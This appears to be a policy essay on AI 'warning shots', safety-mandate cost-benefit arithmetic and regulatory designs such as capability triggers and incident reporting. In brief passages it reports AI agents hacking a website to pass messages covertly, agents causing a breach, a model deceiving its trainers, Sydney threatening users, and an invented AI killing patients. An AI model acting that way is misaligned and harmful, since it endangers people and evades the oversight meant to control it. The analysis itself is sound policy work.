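Many people who want stricter rules hope to avoid choosing between acting with too little evidence and acting too late. They expect AI to cause smaller accidents first, which will persuade the public to support such rules in time to prevent a larger one. Such predictions were still common late in 2026. In November, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI, warned that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

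Some campaigners also criticise this hope. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025), who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, calls it callous to wish for a disaster and naive to expect one to do campaigners' work. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients because it calculates that this would reduce cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators establish the cause, most people have stopped following the story, and some of the rest are arguing about end-of-life care instead.

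The story is invented, so it shows how confusion could arise and not how often it does. Elmore's positive claim is more useful. An event works as a warning if it meets three conditions:

- It provides information that people already know would confirm that AI is dangerous.
- They can recognise this quickly.
- It points to an obvious next step.

The July breach met the first two criteria fairly well. Members of Congress had already included autonomous harmful action in a draft law, and OpenAI said within days that its agents were responsible. The breach met the third poorly, because legislators disagreed about whether the country needed shutdown powers, audits, a duty of care or liability. Congress passed nothing, probably in part because of this disagreement.

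Elmore also thinks experts have wasted earlier warnings. AI safety researchers had agreed for years that if a model deceived its trainers, it would be time to stop. When an Anthropic experiment found something like this, they argued about whether it was what they had meant. In a comment on Elmore's essay, Stefan Torges replies that the experiment was not the kind of public shock political scientists study. He thinks ChatGPT was one, and that it prompted a burst of policymaking, though little of it lasted.

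The essayist Gwern raises a more basic objection in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people were alarmed, but others saw a minor bug that Microsoft could patch, and Sydney soon became a joke. Gwern says early misbehaviour by AI will tend to look incompetent, so people who promise to worry once they see a warning shot will not recognise one. He uses the term more narrowly than usual, only for events in which nothing bad happens, but people can explain away a small disaster too.

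He also notes that people interpret near misses in opposite ways. The Cold War produced several close calls with nuclear weapons but no nuclear war, which can suggest either that the danger was great or that the safeguards worked. The second interpretation has some merit. If half of near misses turned into disasters, the chance of getting through ten unharmed would be about 0.1%. If only one in 100 did, it would be about 90%. Ten harmless near misses are therefore good evidence that such events rarely end in disaster, provided the eleventh resembles the first ten. With AI it may not, because later systems may be able to carry out threats that are funny from current chatbots, such as reporting someone to the police.

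Even a warning shot that everyone recognises might not slow developers down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts winner and loser alike. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster whoever finishes first. A warning shot that doubles its estimate of the damage makes both outcomes worse by the same amount, so it has just as much reason to race. If it instead thinks the chance is 5% for its own system and 10% for its rival's, the warning shot gives it more reason to finish first. The warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for damage.

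The model leaves out frightened employees, customers and voters, and OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026. But a warning has sped up a race before. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans responded by spending heavily on science, education and rockets.

A newer argument is that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons, not to drugs, tankers and reactors. Governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off. Politicians could wait for drug, tanker and reactor disasters because their own lives were not at stake. On this view, a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, so once they understand this they should treat the risk as they would the threat of war. Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, uses a similar comparison to ask why private companies may own such a technology, and cites Dario Amodei's remark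 that AI may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft or cars.

The history of nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent for early action on AI than it sounds. The governments that first understood the bomb built it. Talks on international control began only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they failed. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968, six years after the Cuban missile crisis. Personal danger doesn't reliably make politicians act either. Covid-19 put the British prime minister in intensive care and the American president in hospital, but neither country then made preventing the next pandemic a priority. Still, if politicians came to fear for their own lives, they could impose safety costs on AI before a disaster.

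### A mandate that costs $20 billion a year

Suppose a mandate costs AI developers and their customers $20 billion a year and guards against a disaster that would do $2 trillion of damage. The mandate breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the disaster by one percentage point. For the large developer imagined in the last section, $20 billion would equal the cost of about 17 six-week delays. The $2 trillion is twice the damage from Chernobyl (roughly $1 trillion) and an eighth of the damage from Covid-19 ($16 trillion), using Russell's figures as reported by Gilman.

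The mandate will probably remove only part of the risk. If it removes a quarter, the table shows the most it would be worth paying each year:

| Yearly risk without the mandate | $1 trillion loss | $2 trillion loss | $16 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | $4 billion |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $40 billion |
| 5% | $12.5 billion | $25 billion | $200 billion |
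| 10% | $25 billion | $50 billion | $400 billion |

Someone who estimates the yearly risk at 0.1% should reject the $20 billion mandate whichever loss they expect, and someone who estimates it at 10% should accept it. Between those estimates, the answer depends on the size of the loss. At 1%, the mandate is worth it only for a disaster as costly as Covid-19. For a $2 trillion loss, the mandate is worth it only if the yearly risk is above 4%. That threshold rises to 8% if the mandate costs twice as much and falls to 2% if it costs half as much.

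People who work on AI disagree by much more than that. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Russell said some companies publicly put the risk of human extinction at 10 to 20%, while engineers had told him 60 or 70%. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, on the same panel, did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years" (Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026)). A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, and a 65% risk spread over ten years is about 10% a year. These figures are for extinction, not a $2 trillion loss, but they show roughly how far apart the estimates are.

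None of the estimates is based on a record of accidents, and people can be careless with them. Russell compared the engineers' figures with the limit for European nuclear plants, which he gave as a one-in-10-million chance of failure per year, and concluded that AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". But a probability cannot exceed 100%, so the factor can be at most 10 million. He also compared a yearly risk with a risk over an unstated period.

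Whether a mandate is worth its cost depends partly on the size of the disaster it would prevent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. The paper describes this definition as consistent with California's 2025 law and China's national disaster plan. A mandate costing $20 billion a year could not pay for itself by preventing a $1 billion disaster, even if it prevented one every year. Supporters of such a mandate must therefore be trying to prevent disasters far worse than the minimum in these definitions.

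A cost-benefit calculation is less helpful if the disaster is human extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each gives a loss of $8 quadrillion, so a mandate costing $20 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 400,000. Nobody can detect a change that small, so the same calculation would justify almost any proposal that supporters claimed helped slightly. It would also count against a mandate that raised the risk slightly, perhaps by slowing careful developers while a careless one caught up. For the largest dangers, a mandate's cost therefore matters less than whether there is good reason to think it reduces the risk at all.

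### Rules designed to avoid the usual pattern

A safety mandate may never pass for lack of political will, may be an overreaction when it does pass, or may erode afterwards. Several designs are meant to prevent one or more of these:

| Design | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bills drafted in advance | No political will | The disaster may not be the one the drafters imagined |
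| Duties triggered by measured capabilities | No political will, overreaction | Tests can miss the danger |
| Mandatory incident reporting and investigation | No political will, overreaction | Companies may not notice incidents, or may not report them |
| Dedicated fees | Erosion | A few large companies pay, and gain influence |
| Scheduled reviews | Overreaction | Opponents can use them to weaken a rule once the public has lost interest |
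| Expiry dates | Overreaction | They speed up erosion |

A bill drafted in advance is ready when a policy window opens, and its drafters have had time to estimate its cost and consult engineers. Otherwise legislators may write one in a month, as Congress did after the Henry Clay steamboat fire. But having a bill ready is not enough, as the AI draft of June 2026 showed.

Duties triggered by measured capabilities go a step further. Legislators pass the law now, but the large costs begin only if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. This lets people who disagree about the risk support the same law. The sceptic in the table puts the yearly risk of a $2 trillion disaster at 0.1%, and the $20 billion mandate was worth only $0.5 billion to her, a fortieth of its cost. If she thinks there is a 5% chance in any year that a model will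 trigger the mandate, she expects it to cost $1 billion a year. That is still twice what it is worth to her, but a modest change in the design could win her over. Somebody who expects a model to trigger the mandate soon expects to get nearly all of it. Writing the trigger into law would also meet Gwern's objection, because legislators would decide beforehand what counts as a warning.

All this assumes that the tests catch the dangerous models. At an event for British legislators in September, Russell said his biggest worry about the Hugging Face breach was that thousands of agents working together had done what no single agent could, while standard tests examine one system at a time (mitk.am, *Խուսափելով արհեստական բանականության անվտանգության հետ կապված մղձավանջից*, 2026). Developers also have a reason to avoid finding a capability that would cost them billions, so someone else should run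 the tests or at least repeat them. A trigger is also easiest to support while it seems remote. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause when keeping it might have become expensive, and a legislature could do the same.

Russell prefers to put the burden of proof on the developer. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares slowing AI down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that a company can pass only by showing that its system has the necessary safety properties, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. This is premarket approval, which has worked well in drug regulation. But nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable AI system is safe. Cavers had a similar doubt about licensing drugs in the 1930s. Until there is an accepted test, an approval rule would either stop all new frontier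 models or let regulators approve them on weak evidence. A government that thought the risk high enough might choose to stop them, but it should be open about doing so.

Incident reporting costs little by comparison, and it produces the evidence needed for the other designs. Developers largely decide for themselves what to disclose. mitk.am describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May 2026 to exchange messages through it. The company had not announced this, and replied that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour in training, testing and use. Imogen Stead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants much shorter reporting deadlines and near-real-time monitoring. A legal duty to report should cover incidents during tests, where the July breach began, and near misses well below the $1 billion threshold for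 a catastrophe in several of the bills.

Reports are more useful if an independent body investigates them, as the Chemical Safety Board does for chemical accidents. Elmore fears that people will settle on the wrong cause, and investigators can establish the right one before that happens. They can also stop legislators from banning something unrelated to the incident. But they can't make anyone act on their findings, and companies that expect lawsuits will be tempted to report as little as they can. Protecting those who report promptly would help, as it has in aviation.

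The remaining designs deal with what happens after a law passes. Fees protect a regulator's budget when legislators lose interest, but AI has very few companies to pay them. If a regulator cost $300 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay $50 million and could threaten to move its work abroad. The developers would also want something in return, as drug companies did.

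Lindsey recommends regular reviews so that rules keep up with the technology. A review in the late 1880s could have exempted light cars from the red flag requirement, and reviews every two years could have lowered SB 1047's $100 million threshold as computing got cheaper. Reviewers need the power to tighten a rule as well as loosen it. If they can only loosen it, every review will draw the firms that pay to comply but probably not the people the rule protects.

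Expiry dates make bad laws harder to keep, because supporters have to defend them again, but they do not always work. Congress made most of the Patriot Act's expiring surveillance powers permanent in 2006. Expiry dates also put good laws at risk. In July 2023 the federal programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants against terrorists lapsed because the Senate did not renew it in time, and inspections stopped. The homeowners Gallagher studied lost their flood insurance in much the same way. An expiry date therefore suits a costly emergency measure, such as an order halting all training of new models, better than incident reporting or inspection, which are cheap to keep and most useful in years when nothing seems to be going wrong.
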